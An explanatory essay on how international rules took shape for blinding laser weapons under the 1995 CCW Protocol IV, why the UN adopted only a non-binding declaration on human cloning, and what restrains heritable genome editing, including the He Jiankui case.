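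In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Few ministers or journalists were likely to read the book of expert reports, but the brochure gave them a short account of the weapon and a familiar comparison with gas. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and veterans' groups joined the call for a ban.

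Twelve countries spoke in favour of a ban at a preparatory meeting in August 1994, and the number had risen to 25 by the next meeting, in January 1995. The United States was the only country to oppose any protocol. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the problems a ban would cause for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). Because the conference was likely to require consensus, American opposition alone could have stopped the protocol.

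### The Pentagon changes its mind

In spring 1995 the Chinese state company Norinco displayed a "Portable Laser Disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. The sales leaflet listed "to injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant" among its main uses. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a 42-pound laser device mounted on an M16 rifle. The army described it as a weapon against optical equipment, but army lawyers had noted that it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). Doswald-Beck writes that the two products ended much of the indifference in government ministries, where many officials had assumed such weapons were decades away. The products were also a sign that blinding lasers would spread beyond a few rich armies.

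In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, most of them unknown to the public and much of Congress. The report made it harder for the government to maintain that it was only protecting rangefinders and other ordinary military lasers. The report, press coverage and pressure from the ICRC led the Pentagon to begin a high-level review.

American commanders already had doubts. In early 1995 Marines took experimental lasers to Somalia to help cover the withdrawal of UN troops. Arkin reports that their commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, forbade them to use the lasers to dazzle people. The Marines instead shone a laser on the chest of someone in a threatening crowd, which frightened people away.

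Pressure also grew in Congress. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had urged President Clinton to support a ban. Clinton replied in February that negotiations on lasers might distract from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing, because the three men were among the leading campaigners against landmines. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress signed a letter asking the defense secretary, William Perry, for a policy against deliberate blinding.

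The army nevertheless signed a $16.8 million contract on 31 August for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 training units, and planned to buy about 2,500 in all. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations for a ban. The announcement removed the main obstacle to a protocol just over three weeks before the Vienna conference opened. On 5 October, during the talks, the Pentagon ordered the army to cancel the LCMS.

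Perry was giving up little. His officials said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken it, and the operator often cannot tell whether the beam has hit anyone. American troops also had reason to fear enemy lasers. A Marine Corps document warned that marines who looked at the enemy through binoculars or a rangefinder risked permanent blindness.

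The fullest accounts of the campaign come from participants. Doswald-Beck was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, and Peters was a consultant to Human Rights Watch, so both may give their own side too much credit. But the army was still buying the weapon on 31 August, so the weapon's limited usefulness had not stopped the programme before the campaign made blinding a political issue.

### What does Protocol IV forbid?

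China had taken no public position on a laser ban before Vienna, but on the second day of the conference it said it was ready to negotiate. The chairman of the laser talks, Wolfgang Hoffmann of Germany, set aside only four half-day sessions, because most delegates had come to discuss landmines. The landmine talks ended in deadlock, but on 13 October the conference adopted the laser text as Protocol IV of the CCW.

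Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, or to transfer them to anyone, even if the weapons have other combat functions. Article 2 requires states to take precautions against blinding people with other military lasers, such as training their troops. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental effect of the legitimate use of a laser.

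The protocol does not restrict development, production or stockpiling, although ten states wanted to prohibit production. Four others objected that a production ban would require verification measures and that there was no time to negotiate them. The ban on transfer survived because Austria and others pointed out that a party might otherwise supply the weapon to a country that had not joined and could lawfully use it.

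The United States and Britain also opposed a general ban on blinding as a method of warfare. They feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. The German delegation replied that soldiers were more likely to be blinded than prosecuted for blinding someone.

Delegates argued at length over the definition of the weapon, and a late addition to Article 3 left a possible loophole. The article exempts incidental blinding by lasers "used against optical equipment". A laser fired at a camera may damage the sensor without harming the person watching the screen, but a laser fired at binoculars passes through the glass and burns the user's eyes. Arkin concluded that the protocol protected only the naked eye. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding someone through binoculars is direct and deliberate, so the exemption cannot cover it. Her reading fits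 the word "incidental" better, but an army could still use Arkin's as an excuse.

In November 1995 an American military lawyer proposed an even narrower reading, arguing in an army memorandum that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier with a laser. Leahy and Evans protested, and in May 1996 Perry rejected this interpretation. He added that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money developing weapons it was forbidden to use, although the protocol allowed their development.

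Protocol IV entered into force in July 1998. The UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 111 parties, including China, Russia and the United States. The United States joined only in 2009. South Korea belongs to the CCW but not to this protocol. Iran and North Korea belong to neither, although Iran spoke in favour of a laser ban during the negotiations.

### Did armies give up a weapon?

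The cancellation of the LCMS is the best evidence that the ban changed what a state did. When announcing it, the Pentagon's spokesman linked the decision directly to the talks in Vienna, which he described as a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. The ban had helped to end the programme even though it did not yet bind anyone and a production contract had been signed. Norinco also appeared to have withdrawn its laser from the market by 1996.

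Later compliance is harder to judge. In 2003 the American press reported that North Korean troops had aimed a laser, possibly a ZM-87, at two US Army helicopters near the border with South Korea. The crews were unhurt. If China supplied the laser after joining the protocol in 1998, it broke the ban on transfer, but nobody has shown when or how North Korea obtained it. Fortune (2018) cites a Chinese press report from 2015 that China's army had been updating its "blinding laser weapons". The phrase could refer to lasers that blind sensors, and in any case the protocol does not prohibit development.

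The absence of confirmed battlefield use is reassuring, but blinding lasers are hard to trace because they leave no bullet or fragment, and a rangefinder can cause the same injury as a weapon. Even before the ban, the evidence of use was uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) quotes an American military intelligence centre's judgement that laser eye injuries were "highly probable" in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. At least two American service members suffered laser injuries in the Gulf War of 1991.

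The weapon's weaknesses may explain the restraint since 1995 as much as the protocol does. Soldiers increasingly watch the battlefield on screens, so a laser aimed at their equipment hits a sensor rather than an eye.

### The spread of dazzlers

Dazzlers overwhelm a person's vision with glare, much as oncoming headlights do at night. American troops in Iraq began using green ones at checkpoints in 2006 to warn drivers who did not stop. Troops may shoot a driver who ignores the warning, so a dazzler can save lives by getting the driver to stop first. Protocol IV allows dazzlers because it bans only laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness.

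A laser's effect depends on distance, so one strong enough to dazzle someone far away may burn the retina of someone close to it. The army expected the LCMS to do both with a single beam. It might only dazzle a soldier using binoculars at the limit of its range, but could blind him at 1,000 metres or less. In the 1990s some eye specialists and laser experts thought nobody could build a weapon that would only dazzle. Some newer dazzlers measure the distance to the target and reduce their power when a person is too close, which lowers the risk if the equipment works properly.

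Shortly before the protocol entered into force, Human Rights Watch (1998) warned of an "explosion" of dazzler programmes that might be blinding weapons in disguise. It feared that soldiers could easily use a device sold as a dazzler to blind people intentionally. There is no confirmed case of an army doing so in battle, but the protocol does have a weakness here. It prohibits weapons according to what their makers designed them to do, which is hard for an outsider to judge from the beam alone.

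Armed forces are also beginning to use much more powerful lasers against equipment. In August 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down three Mexican drug cartel drones near the Texas border, as Stone (2026) reports in *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*. A few days later the US Navy's top officer ordered the service to get high-energy lasers to sailors as soon as possible, as Ceder (2026) reports in *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights*. Burning through a drone is lawful under Protocol IV, but even scattered reflections from a powerful laser can injure eyes. In wartime, the duty to take precautions would therefore matter more as these weapons spread.

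### Lasers aimed at ships and aircraft

On 6 February 2023 a Chinese coast guard ship shone a green laser at the *Malapascua*, a Philippine coast guard vessel, near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported that the Philippine Coast Guard called it a "military-grade laser light" and said it had temporarily blinded crew members. China said its ship had used a hand-held speed detector and a green pointer to measure distance and signal directions.

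In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea. The aircraft was supporting a European Union mission to protect merchant ships from attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement. A German defence ministry spokesperson told Business Insider that the crew broke off the flight as a precaution and landed safely in Djibouti. Germany summoned the Chinese ambassador, according to *Germany says China laser targeted aircraft during EU mission* (Burke, 2025). China denied the accusation.

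That November the British defence secretary, John Healey, said the Russian ship *Yantar* had directed lasers at Royal Air Force pilots who were monitoring it north of Scotland. Britain regards the *Yantar* as a spy ship that maps undersea cables, while Russia calls it a research vessel. The Russian embassy in London dismissed the accusations.

No government reported a permanent eye injury in any of these incidents. A failed attempt to blind someone could still break the protocol, but the accuser would have to show that the ship had used a weapon designed to cause permanent blindness. None of the three governments has published such evidence. Warships carry many lasers for other purposes. According to the Lowy Institute, the laser that a Chinese warship pointed at an Australian patrol aircraft in February 2022 was a rangefinder. It was probably strong enough to damage eyes, but rangefinders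 are among the devices the protocol's negotiators most wanted to keep legal.

The incidents also took place in peacetime, at least between the countries involved, whereas the protocol's rules on the use of lasers apply to armed conflict. Governments have dealt with peacetime use separately. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to use lasers in ways that could harm each other's forces in peacetime, after Soviet ships had aimed lasers at American aircraft. When a Chinese destroyer targeted an American patrol aircraft west of Guam in February 2020, the US Navy complained under a code of conduct for unplanned encounters at sea, according to Shephard Media's *USN shines a light on laser incident in Pacific*. The code is not legally binding, but it mentions lasers that could harm people or equipment.

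False reports also make it harder to keep a reliable record. In late 2026 a Facebook user claimed that a laser from a Chinese navy ship had blinded a Filipino soldier aboard the *Sierra Madre*, a grounded ship that serves as a Philippine outpost on Second Thomas Shoal. VERA Files' *NO report of Chinese ship hitting BRP Sierra Madre personnel with laser* (2026) found that the claim was false. Had it been true, the case would have been more serious than the *Malapascua* case, but the Philippines would still have had to show what kind of laser the ship carried and that the protocol applied.

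At Vienna, Austria proposed that the protocol apply "in all circumstances including armed conflict and times of peace", and seven states preferred a rule that broad. The conference agreed only that it would apply in armed conflict, including civil wars, and did not write even that into the protocol. The United States later promised not to use the banned weapons at any time. A peacetime rule would have removed one defence for sailors who aim lasers at foreign crews, but most of them could still have said that their lasers were not designed to blind.

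## Why is there no binding UN ban on human cloning?

The UN has no binding ban on human cloning because governments could not agree on which kinds of cloning to forbid. In talks from 2001 to 2005, they all opposed cloning to produce a baby. But some wanted the treaty to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, and several of the others refused to join any treaty that did. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

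The negotiators of the 1995 laser protocol left production out of their text when including it threatened to delay agreement, but the cloning negotiators found nothing that both sides were willing to leave out. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since, though this is probably due more to the difficulty of doing it safely than to the declaration.

### One technique, two uses

To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg cell, which holds nearly all the cell's DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. They then stimulate the egg to divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. The embryo has almost the same DNA as the animal that supplied the body cell. In 1996, this technique, called somatic cell nuclear transfer, produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

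In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned human embryo in a womb to develop into a baby. In research cloning, which diplomats usually called therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the embryo in a laboratory for about five days and then remove its stem cells, which destroys the embryo. These cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. Researchers hoped to use them to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would not reject, and to test drugs on cells that carried a particular disease.

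### The French and German proposal

In August 2001, several researchers told the US National Academy of Sciences that they planned to clone human beings. That same week, France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to start work on a treaty, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. They proposed to ban only reproductive cloning. Christian Much, the German delegate, said this limit was the only way to get quick results and "win the race against some irresponsible researchers", according to a UN press release. The two governments hoped to have a treaty before the end of 2003.

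Germany disapproved of research cloning and prohibited it under its own law. C-Fam, which campaigned for a total ban, quotes Much in *UN Begins Considering "Clone and Kill" Convention* as calling the narrow ban a "tactical consideration", because arguments over a wider one could last for years.

The United States, Spain, Costa Rica and others wanted a treaty against all cloning of human embryos, and the Holy See, which takes part in UN debates without a vote, supported them. In October 2002, according to another United Nations press release, Much warned that an all-or-nothing approach would help only irresponsible researchers, fraudulent doctors and obscure sects. Liechtenstein's delegate argued that even opponents of all cloning would gain from the narrow treaty, since it would discourage unethical behaviour everywhere without encouraging it anywhere. Delegates also suggested compromises,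 such as a permanent ban on reproductive cloning with a temporary one on research cloning, or a treaty with optional rules on research. None won enough support, and the Assembly postponed the question for a year.

By autumn 2003 the Assembly's legal committee had two rival drafts. Costa Rica's would have banned all human cloning and had 45 sponsors, including the United States. Belgium's would have banned reproductive cloning but let each state choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. It had 14 sponsors, including Britain, China and Japan.

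On 6 November Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the matter for two years. The committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, an official history of the talks. Belgium, Britain, China, France and Germany voted for the delay, while the United States and Costa Rica voted against it. Belgium's delegate said a vote on either draft would be divisive, and supporters of the narrow ban probably also feared losing. In December the Assembly shortened the delay to one year.

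### Why did the other side refuse a narrow ban?

Supporters of a total ban gave their reasons most fully in October 2004. Many of them believed an embryo was a human life from the start, so they considered a treaty against reproductive cloning alone harmful as well as incomplete. The American delegate, Ms Moore, said that such a treaty would in effect authorise people to create an embryo for the purpose of destroying it, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 12th meeting* (2005).

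They also doubted that anyone could enforce a narrow ban. The Philippine delegate said that research would perfect the technique needed to make cloned babies, and that once laboratories held many cloned embryos, no regulation could stop someone from implanting one. Delegates from Nigeria, Kenya and Sierra Leone feared that the demand for human eggs would lead researchers to exploit poor women. Several others thought that adult stem cells, which doctors can collect without destroying an embryo, were a more promising source of treatments.

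Britain replied that it had already banned reproductive cloning while licensing research, and that its law allowed no research on embryos older than 14 days. It expected a national bank of stem cells to keep the demand for eggs low. The British ambassador, Sir Emyr Jones Parry, said that Britain would neither negotiate nor sign a treaty banning both kinds of cloning. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 11th meeting* (2005), Belgium argued that a total ban would fail in practice because the states doing the research would stay out.

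Later events supported parts of both arguments. In 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed to have taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo, which made the benefits of research cloning look close. Investigators later found he had faked the results. His team had used more than 2,000 human eggs, some from paid donors and some from junior members of his laboratory, so the worry about exploitation was well founded. A team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, but no cloned baby is known to have followed. By then many researchers had lost interest in cloning, because in 2006 and 2007 Japanese and American scientists had learned to turn ordinary body cells into cells much like embryonic ones. So the research that had divided the UN mattered less ten years later than either side had expected.

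### From a treaty to a declaration

In October 2004, China offered to accept rules on research cloning in a treaty against reproductive cloning, in what it called a major concession. The offer did not satisfy governments that wanted research cloning banned. Neither side could win enough support, and in November Italy proposed a non-binding declaration. The United States then gave up its campaign for a treaty banning all human cloning, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN sidesteps international cloning ban*.

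Even the declaration caused months of argument. Costa Rica's delegate said the draft was almost the same as Belgium's wording, apart from "a small but clever change" by Italy, which had replaced "being" with "life". Many governments that allowed research cloning could agree to protect human beings, since they did not count a five-day-old embryo as one, but they found it harder to deny that an embryo was human life.

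In February 2005 Belgium asked the legal committee to add a call for states to prohibit human reproductive cloning. The committee rejected this by 55 votes to 52, with 42 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (2005). Governments' views on reproductive cloning had not changed, but Belgium's amendment would also have removed the reference to human life, and Honduras, which had introduced the text, said the changes would cause more division. As a result, the declaration mentions reproductive cloning only in its preamble, where it quotes an earlier UNESCO text. Belgium had to win a separate vote to restore the preamble reference, and the United States voted against it.

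Under the declaration, states should prohibit human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case all cloning is incompatible with human dignity and states should ban it. It can also mean "to the extent that", which lets each government decide what kinds are incompatible. The phrase was also hard to translate, and China's delegate complained about a mistake in the Chinese version.

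Governments took advantage of the declaration's ambiguity. The Washington Times (2005) reported that President Bush said the world had now spoken clearly against human cloning. South Africa's delegate thought the drafters had made the text ambiguous on purpose, and that research cloning was consistent with it because the aim was to protect human life. Britain voted against the declaration because others could read it as a call for a total ban, and said its research would continue, according to the United Nations (2005).

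Only 84 of the UN's 191 members voted for the declaration, and 36 were absent. Britain, China, France, India, Japan and South Korea were among the 34 that voted against it. Canada and Norway also voted against it, even though they prohibited both kinds of cloning at home. Norway did so because the text lacked general support. Germany voted in favour but said after the committee vote that this was "not a day to celebrate".

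### Who held up the agreed ban?

Singapore's delegate complained that governments seeking to ban medical research had "hijacked" an initiative on which everyone agreed. There is a good case for this view, because Belgium's draft would have left every state free to prohibit research cloning on its own territory. Supporters of a total ban could have signed it without changing their laws. By insisting on a total ban, they lost the binding ban on reproductive cloning that nobody opposed.

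The states that wanted a total ban had a reason to refuse a treaty covering only cloned babies. If the UN had banned cloned babies first, the public would have pressed much less for a second treaty on research, and the total-ban side would have lost its best means of getting one. Kenya's delegate also pointed out that states which disliked a total ban could choose not to join. Britain and its allies preferred no treaty to a total ban, and they voted for the 2003 delay.

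Neither side lost much from the failure, because each government could still ban reproductive cloning at home. A majority vote might have produced a treaty text, but it could not have made Britain, China or Japan join, and a ban on a technology is of limited use without the countries most able to develop it. General opposition to cloned babies was therefore not enough to secure a narrow ban. Supporters of a total ban also had to believe that accepting a narrow one would not weaken their case against research cloning, and Belgium's assurances did not persuade them.

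### The rules that do exist

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had already adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights in 1997. Article 11 says that practices contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning, shall not be permitted. The article is clearer than the 2005 declaration but is also non-binding.

The main binding international ban on human cloning is the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), part of the Oviedo Convention, a wider treaty on medicine and human rights. It prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, and allows no exceptions. Its drafters let each country define "human being", which avoided the dispute that later prevented a binding UN ban. Some national ethics committees, including Greece's, therefore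 concluded that the protocol allows research cloning.

This flexibility means that the protocol binds its members to less than its wording suggests, and many countries have not joined. By early 2017, 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 member states had ratified it, according to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017). Turkey ratified it that November, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2019). Germany and Britain have not joined, although both ban reproductive cloning.

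National laws cover more people. By November 2007, more than 50 countries had banned attempts to clone a human being, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. Others have acted since, including China, which made it a crime in 2021 to implant a cloned human embryo. The US Congress has never passed a federal ban on reproductive cloning, although some states have. This is odd because the total ban the United States sought at the UN was stricter than its own law, as The Washington Times (2003) noted. Langlois adds that many national laws mention only nuclear transfer, so they may not cover newer ways of making a clone.

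### UNESCO reconsiders a treaty

In 2007, researchers at the United Nations University recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning that would let states permit controlled research, much as Belgium had proposed. UNESCO asked its International Bioethics Committee, a group of independent experts, whether governments should try again.

The experts changed their advice several times. Their working group recommended a treaty in 2008, called one premature in 2009, and in 2010 again wanted a treaty or at least a moratorium. Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, reports that the United States, Germany and Brazil opposed reopening the question. One expert asked why Germany and Brazil thought a treaty premature in 2010 when they had considered one timely in 2001. By 2011 the experts disagreed with one another, and their chairman said that agreement on a ban would always be impossible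 because people disagreed about the moral status of the early embryo.

The committee called for a ban again in 2015. This time the government representatives who reviewed its work found the recommendation "pertinent and timely". But Langlois saw no practical progress by 2017, and the General Assembly has not reopened treaty talks. The delay matters most for the countries the experts had hoped a treaty would help, poorer ones without their own cloning laws.

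### Why has nobody cloned a person?

The announcements that alarmed diplomats never led to a confirmed birth of a cloned child. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, said a cloned girl called Eve had been born, but it never let independent scientists test her DNA. In January 2004 the fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos said he had placed a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, but he later said she had not become pregnant.

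Technical failure is the best explanation for why nobody cloned a person in the early years. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and monkeys proved harder to clone than sheep. In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They had implanted 79 embryos made from fetal cells in 21 surrogate mothers, which led to two healthy infants. When they used cells from adult monkeys, 181 embryos in 42 surrogates led to two births, and both infants soon died. Anyone trying to clone an adult person would also have to use adult cells, and would have to ask dozens of women to risk miscarriages and sick babies. In 2024 Chinese researchers reported that a cloned rhesus monkey had lived for more than two years, but it was the only survivor from 113 cloned embryos.

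Demand for human cloning is harder to judge. The doctors who announced cloning plans in 2001 claimed to have hundreds of willing couples. Yet most people who cannot conceive have safer options, such as donated eggs or sperm, and a clone would grow up to be a different person from the original.

Law has probably helped by deterring skilled scientists from attempting human cloning. Those able to try it usually work in countries where doing so could mean prison or the end of a career. But the United States has many such researchers, no federal ban and no known serious attempt, so law cannot be the whole explanation. National rules also failed to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies in China in 2018, though gene editing was much more likely than cloning to produce a living child. If scientists learn to clone monkeys reliably from adult cells, the medical risks will deter fewer people, and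 countries without a ban will become more attractive to anyone who wants to clone a human.

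## What holds back heritable genome editing?

No country is known to allow heritable genome editing, but no worldwide treaty forbids it. The main binding international rule against it is Article 13 of the 1997 Oviedo Convention, the European treaty whose protocol bans human cloning. The United States, China, Britain and Germany have not joined the convention. National laws and the danger to the child do more than the convention to hold the technology back.

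One scientist is known to have edited embryos for pregnancy despite these barriers. He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos in November 2018 and later went to prison. Since 2025, several start-up companies have been working towards editing embryos for pregnancy.

### How embryo editing works and fails

To edit an embryo with CRISPR, a laboratory injects an enzyme and a short piece of RNA into an egg at or just after fertilisation. The RNA guides the enzyme to the matching gene, where the enzyme cuts both strands of the DNA. The cell then repairs the cut, either imperfectly, which can disable the gene, or by copying a corrected sequence that the scientists supplied. Sometimes the enzyme cuts in the wrong place, or the repair deletes a long stretch of DNA. The edit may also reach only some of the embryo's cells, which biologists call mosaicism.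 Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. The clinic therefore cannot be sure that the remaining cells are sound.

In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos that had inherited a mutation causing blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the entire chromosome that carried the gene, according to Zimmer (2026). Egli called the consequences "absolutely catastrophic".

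His team then tried base editing, a newer method that changes a single DNA letter and cuts only one strand. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported the first results in June. The team found no large deletions, but in seven of the nine embryos they checked for mosaicism, the cells differed at one of the target genes. All 19 fertilised eggs given the editor as RNA stopped developing within days, while 8 of the 25 given it as a finished protein reached a later stage.

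The version that *Nature* published in September was less reassuring. Large deletions did occur, though much less often than with CRISPR, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Egli said the method could not currently be used safely to help couples have healthy children.

### What does Article 13 forbid?

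Article 13 allows doctors and researchers to modify the human genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes", and only if their aim is "not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants" (Council of Europe, *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13*, 2022).

The rule depends on the doctor's aim. Chemotherapy may damage a patient's sperm or eggs, but it remains lawful because the aim is to treat the cancer. Editing an embryo for a pregnancy is unlawful even if the purpose is to prevent a fatal disease. The future child is already a descendant of the couple who supplied the egg and sperm, so a doctor who aims only to treat that child, with any effect on later generations incidental, is still trying to change a descendant's genome.

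By November 2022, 29 countries, including France, Spain and Switzerland, had ratified the convention, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). Britain never signed because it thought the convention too strict in forbidding the creation of embryos for research. Germany never signed because many there thought it too lax about research on people who cannot consent. The United States, Canada and Japan helped draft the convention and could join, but have not. European Union law fills part of the gap by forbidding gene therapy trials that change a participant's inheritable DNA.

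Each country is responsible for enforcing the convention. Parties must give their courts the power to stop violations and must provide suitable penalties, but no international body inspects fertility clinics. The European Court of Human Rights can advise on what the convention means if a government or the convention's committee asks, but it cannot hear an individual's complaint that rests on the convention alone. In 2021 it turned down the first request for advice, which concerned involuntary psychiatric treatment.

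Supporters of heritable editing had argued that CRISPR made Article 13 out of date. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee began re-examining the article in November 2020 and decided that the conditions for changing it "were not met". In 2022 the committee's successor clarified that the article covers research as well as medical treatment, so nobody may use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, even in a trial. Scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory if an ethics body or regulator approves and national law allows it.

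### The dispute over mitochondrial replacement

Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, have their own small set of genes, which a child inherits from its mother. Faults in these genes can cause fatal disease. To prevent this, doctors can move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child then has the donor's mitochondrial DNA, and a daughter would pass it on to her own children. Britain legalised the technique in 2015, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born using it.

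Opponents say the technique breaches Article 13. In 2013 more than thirty members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly signed a declaration calling the British plan incompatible with human dignity and international law. The British government answered that the technique leaves the DNA in the nucleus unchanged and so is not genetic modification. The wording of Article 13 supports the opponents, since it refers to "any modification in the genome" and mitochondrial DNA is normally counted as part of the genome. But Britain is not a party to the convention, so Article 13 does not bind it.

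Greece is a party, and a clinic in Athens has used a form of mitochondrial replacement to treat infertility. The first child was born in 2019. The doctors could argue that their aim was to help a woman become pregnant and that the new mitochondria were only a means. No international court is known to have ruled on whether the "aim" test allows this.

### Who asked for a pause, and from whom?

Outside Europe, the main international efforts have been statements by scientists. All of those below would allow laboratory research to continue.

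| Year | Who made the call | What they asked for | Whom they asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Organisers of the first International Summit on Human Genome Editing, in Washington | No use in pregnancies until it is safe and society broadly agrees | Mainly scientists and doctors |
| 2019 | Eighteen scientists and ethicists, writing in *Nature* | A halt to use in pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years | Governments |
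| 2023 | Organisers of the third summit, in London | No use for now, because the evidence and public debate are incomplete | Scientists and governments |
| 2025 | Three cell and gene therapy organisations | A ten-year halt | All countries |

The organisers of the 2015 summit called it "irresponsible" to go ahead but avoided the word "moratorium". In 2017 the US National Academies said that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for some serious diseases, and they did not call for a moratorium either (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). The organisers of the second summit, held in Hong Kong days after He's announcement, said that trials were still too risky but that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them.

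The *Nature* article said this approach had failed. Two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, signed it, as did Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments. It called on each government to pledge publicly not to approve any use in pregnancies for a fixed period. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave notice, consulted other countries and established that its own society broadly agreed.

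Several leading scientists disagreed. Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR with Charpentier the following year, preferred strict regulation to a moratorium, which she thought would last indefinitely and offer no route to responsible use. George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, asked how long a moratorium would last and who would decide when to lift it. The proposal addressed both objections by suggesting a term and letting each country decide what happened afterwards. But letting each country decide created a weakness, because once one country allowed heritable editing, patients from anywhere could travel there.

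Governments never made the joint pledge. An expert committee set up by the World Health Organization published proposals for oversight in 2021. That year, the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". The practice remained off limits, but the change made later approval easier to imagine.

The three organisations that called for a ten-year halt in May 2025 represent researchers and companies that work mostly on treatments whose genetic changes patients do not pass on to their children. They estimated that it would "take much more than a decade" to understand the risks of heritable changes. They also had a commercial reason for the call, because a scandal over edited babies could turn the public and regulators against their members' treatments.

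### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team injected CRISPR into the women's eggs along with the sperm to target CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV depend on to enter cells. People who inherit two copies of a version of CCR5 that lacks 32 DNA letters are highly resistant to the virus.

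Neither twin received that version. In one twin, both copies of the gene had changes that nobody had tested for safety or for protection against HIV. The other twin still had one normal copy, so she probably gained little or no protection. He Jiankui's data also suggested mosaicism, meaning that the edits differed between cells in the same embryo. The girls had not needed the editing, because clinics can already wash sperm to keep a father's HIV from infecting the mother or child.

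The journalist Antonio Regalado found documents about the experiment in a Chinese register of clinical trials, and *MIT Technology Review* published his story on 25 November 2018. The Associated Press, which had already interviewed He, published its own story within hours, and He posted videos announcing the births. Three days later he presented the work at the Hong Kong summit and mentioned another pregnancy, from which a third child was born in 2019. He told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that all three were "healthy, beautiful babies", but Zimmer notes that nobody has independently examined them.

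In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the group had forged an ethics certificate. They were charged with practising medicine without a licence, because China had no specific crime of implanting an edited embryo. Guidelines from 2003 already prohibited what He did, but as Zou and colleagues point out, breaking them carried no specific criminal charge or sentence.

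China then changed its laws. In May 2020 it added an article to its Civil Code on research with human genes and embryos. That December it criminalized implanting an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. In July 2024 a national ethics committee called any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed" for now, but left open the possibility of trials once the safety problems are solved and society broadly agrees.

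### Did the norm fail?

The norm against heritable editing failed to prevent He's experiment. Several scientists outside China had known or suspected what he was planning, and some had urged him to stop, but none warned the public. The statements from the summits and academies may have made matters worse, since a determined researcher could conclude that he had met the conditions they listed. The experiment became public through a journalist's search and He's wish for recognition. A private clinic that wanted neither publicity nor a scientific paper might have escaped notice.

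The norm had more effect after He Jiankui's experiment. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him almost unanimously, and the Chinese government imprisoned him under a law that it had to stretch to fit the case. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Rebrikov has not done so, because the Russian authorities have not given him permission. No other birth from an edited embryo is publicly known.

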